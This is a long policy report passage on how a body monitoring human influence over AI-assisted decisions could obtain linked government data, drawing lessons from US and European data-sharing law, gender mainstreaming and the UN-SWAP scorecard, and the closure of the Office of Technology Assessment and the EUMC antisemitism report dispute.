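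The Evidence Act of 2018 created a broader presumption that federal agencies will make their data available to statistical agencies for producing evidence. But Rother, in slides published by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, points out that the presumption doesn't apply where another statute forbids sharing so firmly "as to leave no discretion". The restrictions in section 6103 seem to be of this kind. The act also requires statistical agencies to keep data confidential and use it only for statistical purposes. OMB's 2024 rule, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, sets out how they and their parent departments should carry out those duties.

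A federal commission called in 2017 for a National Secure Data Service to help researchers use government data, and Congress authorised a five-year demonstration of one in 2022. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs the demonstration, and its *Legislation and Alignment* describes the purpose as testing models for linking data across government. NCSES's *Demonstration Projects* counts nearly 40 pilots, about 60% of them complete. But in July 2026, America's DataHub Consortium's leaflet *The National Secure Data Service* still listed the secure computing environment for approved users as "coming soon". The pilots can show how to link records safely, but they don't give BLS permission to see tax data.

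In October 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it would share company-level data with BEA, but only from voluntary surveys, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA* (2026). BEA can use the data to investigate odd movements in the totals and to compare a company's answers to the two agencies. The plan leaves out the economic census, which is held every five years and which businesses must answer. The AEA had wanted BEA to use that census to correct its trade figures, because firms report fewer service exports to BEA than to the Census Bureau. BLS apparently still has no access to tax information. Moving BLS to the Commerce Department, as the White House has proposed, wouldn't be enough to give it that access, since BEA is already there and still can't see partnerships' tax returns.

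### Do firms that hand decisions to AI cut wages and jobs?

A monitor of human influence would need at least five kinds of record to answer this question.

| Record | Who holds it | Who could lawfully link it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm uses AI | Census Bureau | Census Bureau; BEA, where the two agree to share a voluntary survey |
| Whether the AI makes decisions or only assists | The firm, and sometimes its regulator or AI supplier | Anyone the firm permits; a regulator within its own field |
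| Jobs and total pay at the firm | State governments, BLS and the IRS | Census Bureau; BLS, for the state records only |
| Each worker's pay over time | State governments and the IRS | Census Bureau, for approved projects |
| The firm's sales and profits | IRS and Census Bureau | Census Bureau; BEA, for corporations' tax records |

Only the Census Bureau could assemble most of this. It could add a question about whether staff review the AI's decisions, match each firm's answer to its payroll records, and follow jobs and pay for a few years before and after the change. It would also have to compare these firms with similar ones that kept people in charge, because a firm that automates its decisions may have been planning job cuts anyway.

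Even then it might find too few firms to study. About 20,000 businesses answer each round of the fortnightly survey. If 1% of them let AI make important decisions, a round would include only 200 such firms across all industries. Combining the six rounds that cover the full sample would give about 1,200, which is enough for a national estimate but probably too few for an estimate of, say, insurance companies in Ohio.

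BLS has good records of jobs and pay but doesn't know which firms use AI. The Census Bureau might not be able to tell BLS, even under the 2002 act, because it chooses the firms to survey from its own register, and the name and address attached to an answer may have come from a tax form.

A new observatory with no statute of its own would have even fewer options. It could apply to BLS as a research organisation, since BLS lets eligible researchers use confidential data, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor Stats Bureau Updates Researcher Data Access Forms* (2026). It could also try to persuade the Census Bureau to link the data and publish the results. Or it could ask firms for their own records, though firms that had just replaced half their staff would probably be the least willing to provide them.

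FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* describes the Workforce Transparency Act, a Senate bill that would create a public database on AI's effects on work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it. The database would be of limited help to a monitor because participation would be voluntary and companies would have to anonymise and aggregate their data. A monitor could learn that AI use rose in an industry and that employment fell, but not whether both happened at the same firms.

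### British and European law

British law makes it easier to pool data. The ONS has one main business register, which it builds from value-added tax and payroll tax records. The Digital Economy Act 2017 gives it access to public bodies' data for statistical work and lets it require data from larger businesses. If a government department refuses, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, can put the matter before Parliament. The ONS could therefore match its AI survey to payroll records without the restrictions on sharing tax data that American agencies face. An outside observatory couldn't use these powers and would have to apply under another part of the act, which lets accredited researchers work with de-identified government records.

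The European Union amended its statistics regulation in 2024 so that national statistical offices and Eurostat can request data from private companies when they need it for European statistics. This could eventually extend to records that only AI companies hold, such as how often customers let an AI agent act without approval. But a request has to serve an official European statistic, and none covers human influence, so the subject would have to be added to the official programme before the power could help a monitor.

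### The case for keeping the barriers

Governments get much of their information because people trust them with it. According to the National Academies, people commonly believe that voluntary tax payment depends on confidentiality, and the IRS holds that statistical uses must not interfere with collecting tax. This is more a belief than a measured effect, but the IRS has reason to be cautious. If sharing made even a few businesses hide income, the government would lose revenue and the Census Bureau's register would get worse.

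Confidentiality also protects people from their own government. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army round them up for internment. Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and legislators can do the same to any strict statute.

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order against "information silos", directing the heads of federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with each other, as far as the law allows. His stated reason was to fight waste and fraud. The order also seeks to give the Labor Secretary wide access to unemployment records, which come from the state systems that supply the BLS register. This is very different from the sharing the AEA wants, because the purpose of looking for fraud is to find particular people, while a statistical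 agency may use a firm's record to improve a total but may not act against the firm.

A dispute over tax records has since shown how data sharing can go wrong. In 2025 the IRS agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), under a part of the tax code unrelated to statistics. ICE asked for about 1.28 million records. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly barred the sharing in November, and in early 2026 she wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to Roll Call's *House Democrats grill IRS chief over data-sharing concerns* (2026). The case was under appeal in March. Roll Call also reports that members of Elon Musk's government efficiency team at the Social Security Administration had improperly shared sensitive personal data with a political advocacy group.

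FedScoop's *IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement sidesteps Congress's authority, amicus brief argues* describes a brief in which 115 Democratic members of Congress argued that the agreement had damaged voluntary tax compliance. It also reports that a judge in Massachusetts blocked ICE from using the information, partly because of the "high potential for misidentification". The IRS had matched about 47,000 of the records ICE wanted, or fewer than 4%. A few wrong matches make little difference to an estimate of average wages, but in immigration enforcement each one could send agents to the wrong person's home.

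Section 6103 didn't prevent the disclosures, but it gave the courts grounds to stop them. That is a good reason for a monitor of human influence not to ask for a general right to pool data. A database that combined everyone's wages, benefits, taxes and media habits would greatly help a government that wanted to control its citizens, so a body set up to measure the loss of human influence could contribute to that loss.

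This argument is much weaker against letting BLS see the names, industries and payrolls of businesses. BLS already protects similar records that it gets from the states, and the proposed changes would have applied the tax code's penalties to its staff. Some risk remains, because some of the businesses are individuals working for themselves, and the Treasury Department's version would also have let state employees see some of the data. NCSES also presents the National Secure Data Service as supporting the administration's aim of eliminating "data silos". A business owner who has read about the IRS and ICE may not believe that this time the sharing is only for statistics.

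### Linking records without pooling them

Record linkage, or joining the records that different agencies hold on the same person or firm, doesn't require one big database. Researchers can work in a secure data centre, where the records stay on government computers and officials check every result before it leaves. Cao and colleagues' study went through such a check. But approval can take months, and projects that use the Census Bureau's confidential data normally have to benefit the bureau's own work too. This arrangement suits a single study better than an annual indicator.

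Another method relies on a trusted third party. Two agencies use the same secret key to turn each firm's identification number into a code, and send only the codes to a separate organisation, which finds the matches. An analyst then receives the AI answers and payroll figures for each matched firm, without its name. One of NCSES's pilots tests a form of this method, known as privacy-preserving record linkage. Everyone has to trust whoever keeps the key, and the analyst may still recognise a very large firm from its payroll.

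Failed matches can also bias the result. Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size start using AI to make decisions, and 50 of them later close. If the closed firms drop out of the payroll file and the analyst studies only the matched firms, the results will miss the 5% of jobs lost in the closures. An analyst who could see the names would probably notice that the missing firms had gone out of business.

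Secure multiparty computation also lets agencies or companies calculate a total without showing anyone their figures. Suppose three companies cut 12, 30 and 5 jobs. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three computers. The first company might split 12 into 50, −20 and −18. Each computer adds up the parts it receives, and the three subtotals add up to 47. The computers' operators can't work out what any company reported, provided that they don't share the parts they receive.

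A city partnership in Boston has used this method to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from employers' payroll data. An observatory with no legal powers could do something similar with companies that agreed to take part. The computation is slower than ordinary analysis, and the analysts have to decide in advance exactly what to calculate. They also can't look through the records for mistakes, so an employer that entered its payroll in thousands of dollars instead of dollars might spoil the total without anyone knowing why.

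Agencies can also publish synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. America's DataHub Consortium's *Project Awards* describes a pilot that used a survey of people with new doctorates to test ways of checking results from synthetic data. The pilot ended in January 2026. The consortium's *Site Map* lists a similar project for the Annual Business Survey. An observatory could use synthetic records to write and test its analysis, then ask the agency to run it on the real ones. It shouldn't rely on the synthetic results alone, because the artificial records reproduce only the patterns their makers built in. A connection between automated decisions and job cuts, for example, might be missing from the synthetic data if nobody had thought to preserve it.

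## Gender equality: every agency's task or one unit's

Linking records is useful only if agencies collect the right ones, and a tax office or a court has little reason to record human influence unless told to. Most agencies used to treat equality between women and men as a similar side issue. To change this, governments have tried mainstreaming, which makes a concern part of every agency's ordinary work, and special units that work only on that concern.

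At a United Nations (UN) conference in Beijing in 1995, governments committed themselves to mainstreaming, which meant that officials would analyse how a decision would affect women and men before they took it. For example, a transport ministry's own planners would check whether bus routes designed for office commuters also suit people who drop off children on the way to a part-time job, most of whom are women. A women's ministry might not hear about the routes until it was too late to change them.

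Sceptics worried that if every agency were responsible for gender equality, none would take responsibility for it. A ministry could also use mainstreaming as an excuse to close its women's unit, claiming that all its staff now did the unit's work. The Beijing plan had partly guarded against these risks by also calling for a central unit in each government to help the other ministries with mainstreaming.

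### What evaluators found

The sceptics' worry proved well founded among aid donors. The African Development Bank's *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2011) brings together 26 evaluations of donors' work on gender or women, dating from 1990 to 2010. According to GSDRC, which summarises development research, all 26 similarly found that donors had not widely carried out mainstreaming.

iKNOW Politics' *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2013), a short summary of the bank's work, lists some of the causes. Leaders didn't consistently make the subject a priority, and the organisations lacked accountability and incentives. The result was what development specialists call "policy evaporation". For example, a donor's strategy might promise that irrigation will help women farmers, the plan for one country might mention women once, and the engineers' contract might specify only the length of the canals.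 The promise would have disappeared without anyone deciding to drop it.

Many donors monitored their work so poorly that they struggled to identify any changes in gender equality. The 26 evaluations are therefore good evidence that donors neglected mainstreaming, but weaker evidence about what it achieves when an organisation takes it seriously.

The European Union did little better, although its treaties oblige it to promote equality between women and men in all its activities. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) covers the years from 2014 and concludes that the European Commission had not yet lived up to its commitment. Malay Mail (2021) reports that the auditors blamed gaps in data and a lack of gender analysis. They also found that the Commission lacked specific enough tools for promoting equality through a budget worth about €1.1 trillion over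 seven years. Asked about political resistance to such analysis, one auditor called it a "sensitive question".

The EU did have a specialist body at the time, the European Institute for Gender Equality in Vilnius, which collects statistics and publishes an index comparing member countries. But the institute can't make the Commission's departments analyse their spending, so its expertise helps only the departments that choose to use it.

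The auditors later examined gender alongside four other concerns that cut across the EU budget: climate change, biodiversity, sustainable development and the digital transition. They inspected 11 programmes and found major differences in how the Commission had built the five concerns into them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. The Commission was responsible for all five, so a general weakness there can't explain the differences. Targets may partly explain them. The EU had set a share of its budget to spend on climate action, for instance, but not on gender equality.

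### UN Women and its scorecard

In July 2010 the UN General Assembly created UN Women by merging four smaller bodies: a division that supported negotiations between governments, a special adviser's office, a research and training institute, and a development fund. Its head held the rank of under-secretary-general, level with the heads of much larger agencies. It also had the task of coordinating the rest of the UN's work on gender equality and holding other UN bodies to account.

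Its main tool for this is a scorecard, the UN System-wide Action Plan (UN-SWAP), which began in 2012. UN bodies rate themselves on a common set of indicators, such as whether they have an up-to-date gender policy. For each indicator, they report that they miss, approach, meet or exceed the requirement, or that it doesn't apply. UN Women then audits the evidence, according to the World Health Organization, one of the bodies scored.

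UN Women also publishes each body's results separately. Its *UN-SWAP 2.0 entity performance results 2023* covers 74 bodies, which make up 96% of the UN system. A government that funds one of these bodies can therefore see whether that body lags behind the others. The donors in the African Development Bank's synthesis seem to have faced no comparable pressure.

According to UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025), the share of applicable ratings that met or exceeded the requirements rose from 34% in 2012, when 55 bodies reported, to 64% in 2018, with 66 bodies, and 80% in 2024, with 75. Bodies with a technical focus had the lowest share in 2024, at 63%, while every other group was above 80%.

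UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 Summary, Analysis and Key Insights 2018-2024* (2025) gives a 2018 score of 57%, which makes the rise to 2024 look like 23 percentage points instead of 16. The difference seems to come from counting "not applicable" ratings in the 2018 total. That year, about 58% of all ratings met or exceeded the requirements and about 10% were "not applicable". Leaving those out, as UN Women did for later years, gives 58 ÷ 90, or about 64%. Outsiders can find this mistake only because UN Women publishes the breakdown as well as the total.

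Even the correct total conceals a lot, because it gives equal weight to easy and difficult requirements:

| What UN bodies reported for 2024 | Share of bodies |
|---|---|
| Considered gender in their audits | 97% |
| Had senior managers who championed gender equality | 95% |
| Tracked their spending on gender equality | 63% |
| Employed equal numbers of women and men at all professional levels | 43% |
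| Met their financial benchmark for gender equality | 36% |

An organisation can meet the championing requirement with a few speeches, but it has to move money or change whom it employs to meet the last two requirements. Seven bodies exceeded their financial targets in 2018, and the number was still seven in 2024.

Some indicators also reward support for the scorecard itself. UN Women's *UN-SWAP In-depth Review of Performance Indicators 6 and 7* (2025) reports that the share of bodies with the top rating for leadership rose from 36% to 68% between 2018 and 2024, as more senior managers promoted the scorecard's indicators. The indicator that improved most, by 51 percentage points, covers joint work on gender and reviews of other bodies' scorecards. These activities may be useful, but an organisation can do them without changing anything for the women its programmes are meant to help. Only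 30 of the 75 bodies had evaluated their own gender mainstreaming in the previous five to eight years.

UN Women has responded with a new version of the scorecard that gives more weight to results. Under the stricter criteria, WHO's score fell from 82% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. WHO says its commitment hasn't changed, which may well be true, but we can't tell from the two scores whether its performance also got worse. Using both versions for a time would have helped, as it would have when the Census Bureau changed its question about AI.

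UN Women had help writing the new version from the bodies it scores. It held 35 one-to-one meetings with them and 13 working group meetings. This consultation makes practical requirements and honest reporting more likely, but it also lets the bodies argue for easier requirements. UN Women also scores itself, and it met or exceeded all 16 of its applicable requirements in 2024, according to its *UN-SWAP 2.0 Performance 2024* (2025). A gender equality agency ought to do well on these requirements, but an outside auditor's rating would be more convincing.

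It is also hard to know how much of the rise since 2012 the scorecard caused. Governments and staff were pressing UN bodies for other reasons, and there was no similar group of unscored bodies for comparison. The scorecard probably got more of them to adopt policies, training and tracking systems, since it measured exactly those things and made their absence public. Its effect outside the UN's offices is much less certain. UN Women's executive director told her board in September 2026 that only 24 of 138 national AI strategies refer to gender, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *(1st meeting) UN-Women Executive Board, Second Regular Session 2026* (2026).

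### When a special unit has influence

Many governments have a women's ministry, office or commission. Dorothy McBride Stetson and Amy Mazur's 1995 book *Comparative State Feminism* compares how much these units achieved in 14 countries. The more influential ones tended to be central offices that worked across ministries and had the support of active women's organisations outside government. Units without such allies, or in minor ministries, found it harder to get other officials' attention.

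A network of researchers that the two helped to lead later studied about 130 policy debates in 13 democracies, on subjects such as abortion, job training and political representation. For each debate, they asked whether the unit supported what the women's movement wanted and whether it got other participants to discuss the issue in its terms. They called a unit an "insider" if it did both, "marginal" if it took the movement's side but nobody adopted its terms, and "symbolic" if it did neither. A country's unit could be an insider in one debate and symbolic in another, and the researchers found no single way for units to succeed.

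Australia combined a central unit with mainstreaming. From 1984 its federal departments had to explain how their budgets would affect women, and an office in the prime minister's department compiled the answers. Ignoring a request from the prime minister's own staff was riskier for a department than ignoring one from a small women's ministry. But a government can take this advantage away, as Australia's did in 2004 when it moved the office to the department for family services. The office returned to the prime minister's department only in 2013.

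These studies looked at units that were trying to change laws, whereas a monitor mainly needs other agencies to send it data and take its findings seriously. Rank and a remit across government would probably help with both. A monitor would need to be more careful about outside allies. Journalists and researchers could help by noticing when an agency stops reporting, but if the monitor worked too closely with campaigners, people who disagreed with them might distrust its figures.

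The gender units in UN bodies show that a special unit can exist without much influence. Of the 75 bodies in the scorecard, 57 have a gender unit, but only 17 of these units have a head at the senior grade of P5 or above. In 29 bodies the unit also handles other concerns, such as disability, racism or the environment. This may save money and win the unit more allies, but it leaves less time for gender equality.

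### The plan to merge UN Women

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed merging UN Women with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) as part of UN80, a programme of reforms and savings. According to the UN80 Initiative's *Preliminary Findings from the Strategic Merger Assessment of UNFPA and UN Women* (2026), UNFPA concentrates on population and on sexual and reproductive health, while UN Women works on international norms, coordination within the UN and projects of its own.

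The UN's assessment team found fairly little overlap in the practical work of UN Women and UNFPA but still considered a merger "technically sound" under certain conditions, including that both mandates survive. Health Policy Watch's *Controversy Over Merger Between UN Women and UNFPA Continues* reports that the team expected savings of about $32–38 million a year once the merger was complete. This would be less than 2% of the roughly $2.2 billion the two agencies together spent in 2024, before counting the cost of the merger itself.

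A merger would save little on duplicated work if the agencies mostly do different things. Fòs Feminista's *Getting UN80 Reforms Right* (2026) puts the overlap at 20–30% of their work and warns that the merger would weaken UN Women's coordinating role. Fòs Feminista is an advocacy group that wants the UN to reject the plan, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the official assessment also suggests that the overlap is small.

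The danger to coordination seems real, because UNFPA spends more than twice as much as UN Women. The head of a combined agency would have to deal with clinics, emergencies and donors, and might have little time to chase a technical agency for its scorecard. But other UN bodies might take a larger agency more seriously. The 2010 merger was less risky, because all four bodies worked on gender equality and merging them created a more senior organisation devoted to it.

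Governments have been reluctant to merge UN Women and UNFPA. De Grado reports in *La posible fusión de ONU Mujeres y UNFPA preocupa por el riesgo* that nine of them, including Brazil, Canada and Spain, wrote to Guterres with their doubts. According to a joint letter from the two agencies (UNFPA, 2026), their boards decided at their 2026 annual sessions that they had too little information to recommend a merger. UN Women's board added that nobody could guarantee the mandates would be protected.

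At the boards' request, the agencies also worked out alternatives to a merger. They could plan together in countries where both have staff, share a strategy on violence against women, combine their work on gender data, and share offices and services. UN Women's chief of staff told its board that these would bring smaller gains than a merger but cost less to introduce. The merger was still undecided on 28 September 2026, when a British minister said that there was not enough evidence to justify it "at this time", according to UK Parliament's *UN Population Fund and UN Women* (2026).

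### Mainstreaming human influence

The British government's 2023 plan for AI was a kind of mainstreaming, with a central risk team that relied on departments' goodwill. Experience with gender equality suggests that goodwill isn't enough. A central unit has to define what agencies should report, collect a report from each one, and publish the results by agency, naming those that sent nothing.

To monitor human influence, the unit could ask the tax office, the courts and the police the same few questions every year, such as how often staff overrule software. Each agency would use its own expertise to collect the answers. If the police left their answers blank three years running, journalists and members of parliament could ask why.

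The unit should not score procedures just because they are easier to check. A court could get full marks for having an AI policy, training its judges and appointing a senior champion, even if its judges signed every draft the software produced. UN Women took more than a decade to start moving its scorecard from procedures towards results.

Gender equality also has an agreed unit of measurement, a big advantage that human influence lacks. If 40 of a tax office's 100 managers are women, the share is 40%, and a hospital or an army can calculate its own share in the same way. People argue about what equality requires and how to record people who are neither men nor women, but they can usually agree on the count.

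Even with an agreed unit, gender data took years to collect and are easy to lose. When UN Women began its data programme, Women Count, only 26% of the data needed to track the UN's gender equality goal were available, according to the executive director. The figure has since reached 63%. But UN Women warned in 2025 that cuts to survey funding had left 25% less gender data available (Global Issues, *Gender equality*, 2025).

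Nobody has an equivalent count for human influence. Suppose software recommends decisions on 100 benefit claims, and staff approve 95 and change five. One agency might report human influence of 5%, because staff changed five outcomes. Another might report 100%, because staff could have changed any of them. A third might report 30%, because staff read only 30 of the files properly. All three figures would be truthful, but ranking the agencies by them would be meaningless because each measures something different.

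If a government told every agency tomorrow to report on human influence, it would therefore probably cause the same confusion seen in business surveys of AI use, on a larger scale. The central unit could instead try two or three definitions in a few willing agencies, and have experienced staff redo some of the decisions to see which definition best detects careless approval. It would make sense to extend the duty to every agency only after this trial.

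## When a single monitor is closed or holds back a finding

If one central unit defined human influence, collected every agency's figures and published the results, the public would depend on that unit to survive and to publish what it found, neither of which is certain. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its adviser on new technology. In 2003 the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia (EUMC) held back a report on antisemitism that it had commissioned.

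### Congress's adviser on technology

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, members of Congress complained in the 1960s that they had to judge the government's technical projects on the word of the scientists who would spend the money. Congress created OTA in 1972 to provide "early indications" of technology's likely benefits and harms, including social and political ones. A monitor of human influence would have a similar job, but it would track the same quantities every year, whereas OTA wrote separate studies. Even in 1972, some members suggested that GAO or the Congressional Research Service could do the work for less.

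A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director for up to six years. OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for it, or if the director consulted the board first. Federal departments had to give it the information it requested. OTA described Congress's options but didn't recommend any.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from 1985, so the office also relied heavily on contractors. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over 20 years.

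### Why Congress closed it

The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 wanted to cut government spending, including Congress's own. Their main stated reason for ending OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on the legislative budget, said that GAO and the research service "can do the same thing as OTA", though he admitted that OTA had done a good job. Other critics thought OTA was too slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had already decided.

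Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a former Democratic congressman, rejected the charge in 2016, saying OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed, "so they said so". Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on the board didn't remove the suspicion, partly because Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence.

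It is hard to tell which reason mattered most. Senators had complained about duplication as early as 1979, but OTA survived. The new factor in 1995 was a majority looking for cuts. AIP, which publishes science policy news, cited an article from that February that called OTA "the sacrificial lamb of the legislative branch". OTA was also easy to cut because few members had a personal stake in it. Critics said it served mainly its board, whose 12 voting members were about 2% of Congress.

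### What Congress lost and what GAO picked up

Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that many people advised Congress but had agendas, and that Congress might have no way to sort through their advice. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the research service. A Senate committee objected that this would harm the service, and the transfer never happened. Congress closed OTA on the grounds that others could do its work, but didn't give them the people or money to do it.

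Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at borders, in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. By April 2020 it had published 16, or fewer than one a year. OTA's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. GAO also did other technical work, and counted nearly 200 science and technology products for 34 congressional committees in 2018 alone (GAO, 2019). The main loss was probably broad studies of where a technology might lead, at a time when the web, smartphones and social media were spreading.

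GAO set up the new team in January 2019, at Congress's direction. The team started with 49 people, reached 116 in 2021 and expected to have 149 by September 2022 (GAO, 2022). That would have exceeded OTA's old limit of 143, though the team also audits government science programmes. MeriTalk's *GAO Chief* reports that in June 2025 GAO's head credited the expansion with 32 technology assessments. GAO eventually took on much of OTA's work, but rebuilding the capacity took more than 25 years.

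He gave that figure in a letter warning against another cut. A House subcommittee had just voted to reduce GAO's budget by 48%, and he said GAO would lose some of its specialists as a result. Democrats on the panel attributed the cut to White House anger about GAO's investigations into withheld spending, which were unrelated to technology assessment. GAO avoided the cut but still lost almost 200 employees, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. A technology team inside a large audit office is harder to abolish than a small separate office, but disputes over the audit office's other work can still harm it.

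OTA might also have missed a slow loss of human influence. A report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, criticised OTA for overlooking social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. If the criticism is fair, a dedicated body with a wide remit can still miss signals that span several fields, perhaps because it organises its work into separate studies.

### The report on antisemitism

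The EU created the EUMC in Vienna in 1997 to supply what EUMC (2006) calls "objective, reliable and comparable data" on racism, xenophobia and antisemitism. It had about 30 staff and a network of 15 national contact organisations, one in each member state. The network collected the data, but the EUMC decided what to publish.

In March 2002, as attacks on Jews were rising in several countries, the centre commissioned a study from the Center for Research on Antisemitism at Berlin's Technical University, according to the German weekly Jungle World. The study drew on reports from the 15 national organisations. The February 2003 draft, *Manifestations of anti-Semitism in the European Union* (Bergmann and Wetzel, 2003), described a wave of incidents that peaked between late March and mid-May 2002. Many perpetrators were unknown. Those identified were mainly right-wing extremists, radical Islamists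 and young Muslims, according to the draft, which noted that many of the young Muslims faced exclusion and racism themselves.

The centre didn't publish the draft. The Financial Times reported this on 22 November 2003, and a public argument followed. Its main points appear in the draft itself, in The Forward's *E.U. Accused of Burying Report on Antisemitism Pointing to Muslim Role*, and in Bernstein (2003), in *European Group Takes Wraps Off Study Linking Muslims and Anti-Semitism*:

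| Point in dispute | The centre's objection | What the authors said or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The national reports covered too short a time. | Bergmann said he had raised concerns about the method, but officials told him to finish. |
| Data | The figures were too unreliable for comparisons between countries. | The draft stated that an exact comparison was impossible. |
| Definition | It counted some hostility to Israel as antisemitism. | Bergmann said that hostility to Israel often, though not always, becomes antisemitic. |
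| Perpetrators | It stigmatised whole communities for the acts of individuals. | The draft warned that its timing might exaggerate the share of Arab or Muslim perpetrators. |

The centre was right about the period, because the national organisations had concentrated on 15 May to 15 June and so mostly missed the peak. But the centre had itself commissioned the reports, and the authors had disclosed many of the weaknesses. The objection about stigma is different, because even if better data had confirmed the finding, the centre would still have worried about its effect on Muslims. Juliane Wetzel, one of the authors, called the decision political. Beate Winkler, the centre's director, denied this and said the report gave no credible basis for its conclusions.

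Both accounts may be partly true. The centre had asked its network for a longer study in early November, before the Financial Times story, so it apparently didn't intend to drop the subject. But the draft already included a preface in the names of Winkler and the centre's chair, which said the draft clearly showed an increase in antisemitic activity, and a notice that the authors' opinions weren't necessarily the centre's. The centre could have published the draft with that notice and a list of its objections.

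The centre released the report on 4 December, still insisting that it was "not fit for publication", but only after others had published it. Agence Europe's *Zimeray publishes extracts of undisclosed report from Vienna Observatory* (2003) reports that François Zimeray, a French member of the European Parliament, circulated extracts on 29 November. JTA's *Defying E.U. ban, Jewish groups post report on anti-Semitic attacks* describes how the European Jewish Congress put the report online two days later. By the time the centre released it, many readers knew it as a report the EU had hidden, which probably drew more attention to its claims than an ordinary release would have.

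### The replacement report and the new agency

The centre published a much longer study in March 2004. EUMC's *Manifestations of Antisemitism in the EU 2002* covers two years instead of a few weeks and uses common guidelines for all 15 countries. An independent scholar, Alexander Pollak, assessed the quality of each country's data. The study found increases in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

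The better method didn't end the argument. *Anti-Semitism study was made 'politically palatable'* (Carstens, 2004) reports that the new study put most of the blame on young white men influenced by right-wing groups, as well as on young Muslims. Elan Steinberg of the World Jewish Congress accused the centre of "moral cowardice", though other Jewish leaders praised the study. The two reports could have differed because the second covered a longer period, since the first draft had warned that its timing might exaggerate the Muslim share. But because the centre had hidden the first report, critics had reason to suspect that it had softened the second.

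After consulting Jewish organisations, the centre (EUMC) published its *Working definition of antisemitism* in 2005. Two years later the EU replaced the centre with the Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), whose mandate covers fundamental rights in general, not just racism and related prejudice. The dispute of 2003 may have had little to do with this change. FRA continued to report on antisemitism, and its ninth update gave figures from 2002 to 2012 where they existed. Under the wider mandate, the agency has to divide its staff between antisemitism and subjects such as privacy and children's rights, but its survival no longer depends on a single subject.

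### Who can correct the monitor?

A monitor needs to be independent of the people it reports on, or they could make it soften its findings. But someone also has to be able to correct it when it publishes a mistake or withholds a sound result. These needs conflict because whoever can correct a monitor can often punish it too.

Armin Laschet, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Parliament had suspended €200,000 of the EUMC's funding until the centre cleared up what he called "the blending of politics and science", according to DW's *EU's Anti-Semitism Study Dogged by Controversy* (2003). The suspension gave the centre a strong reason to explain itself, but it could also teach a later director to avoid any decision that might anger Parliament, including a correct one.

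Several remedies can reduce this conflict, though each deals with only part of it.

**Fixed terms** do little to protect a director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding if one person can end them early. The BLS commissioner whom Trump fired in 2025 was in the middle of a four-year term. OTA's director had a six-year term, but its board could remove him at any time. The board had six members from each party, so a majority needed at least one vote from each side, which was probably better protection than the term itself. The law could also require a stated cause for dismissal, such as misconduct, and a public hearing.

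**Multi-year funding** guards against closure through the budget. Congress funded OTA one year at a time, so the new majority could end it within months without repealing the law that created it. That law is still in force, and Congress could revive OTA by giving it money. A five-year grant would probably have carried OTA past the next election, but a legislature can take back money it has already granted, as Congress did with a small part of OTA's 1995 budget. Multi-year funding also protects a bad monitor for longer, so it needs to come with some other means of correction.

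**Published methods and data** let outsiders find errors without any power over the monitor. If the EUMC had released the 15 national reports as they arrived, with victims' details removed, other researchers could have judged whether the data supported the draft. Publishing the monitor's definition also helps, especially if the monitor records cases just outside it. The 2004 report argued that attacks on Jews for Israel's policies should be monitored even where they didn't meet its strict definition of antisemitism. A monitor of human influence could likewise list decisions that staff had read but never changed, and let readers decide whether those count as human influence.

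**Outside peer review** guards against weak methods, but it works best before anyone collects the data. A reviewer in May 2002 could have told the EUMC that a month of reports would be too little. It also matters who chooses the reviewers. When experts disputed OTA's study of the missile shield, OTA's director picked three analysts, who told him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence, but the study's critics weren't neutral either, since they included staff of the missile programme's own office. A scientific academy could choose reviewers for a monitor of human influence. Review takes time, though, and was one reason OTA's reports came late.

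**A right to publish dissent** guards against managers who suppress a finding. It would have let the Berlin researchers publish their results and the EUMC explain why it didn't accept them, much as agencies could state their dissent in the classified estimate on Iraq. The right should come with a deadline. If the EUMC had been required to publish any commissioned report within three months, with its objections attached, the draft would have appeared in May 2003 and nobody would have needed to leak it. But newspapers may repeat a flawed claim about a minority and leave out the objections. A monitor could reduce this risk by putting the objections in the summary.

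**A second body able to repeat the work** guards against the widest range of failures, including closure, and the earlier calculations show how much it can add to detection. But it needs the necessary staff in place before the first body closes. In 1995 Senator Daniel Inouye warned that GAO's staff were "auditors and accountants, not scientists", and GAO then took seven years to produce its first technology assessment. A more capable second body also makes it easier to argue, as Packard did, that the first is wasteful.

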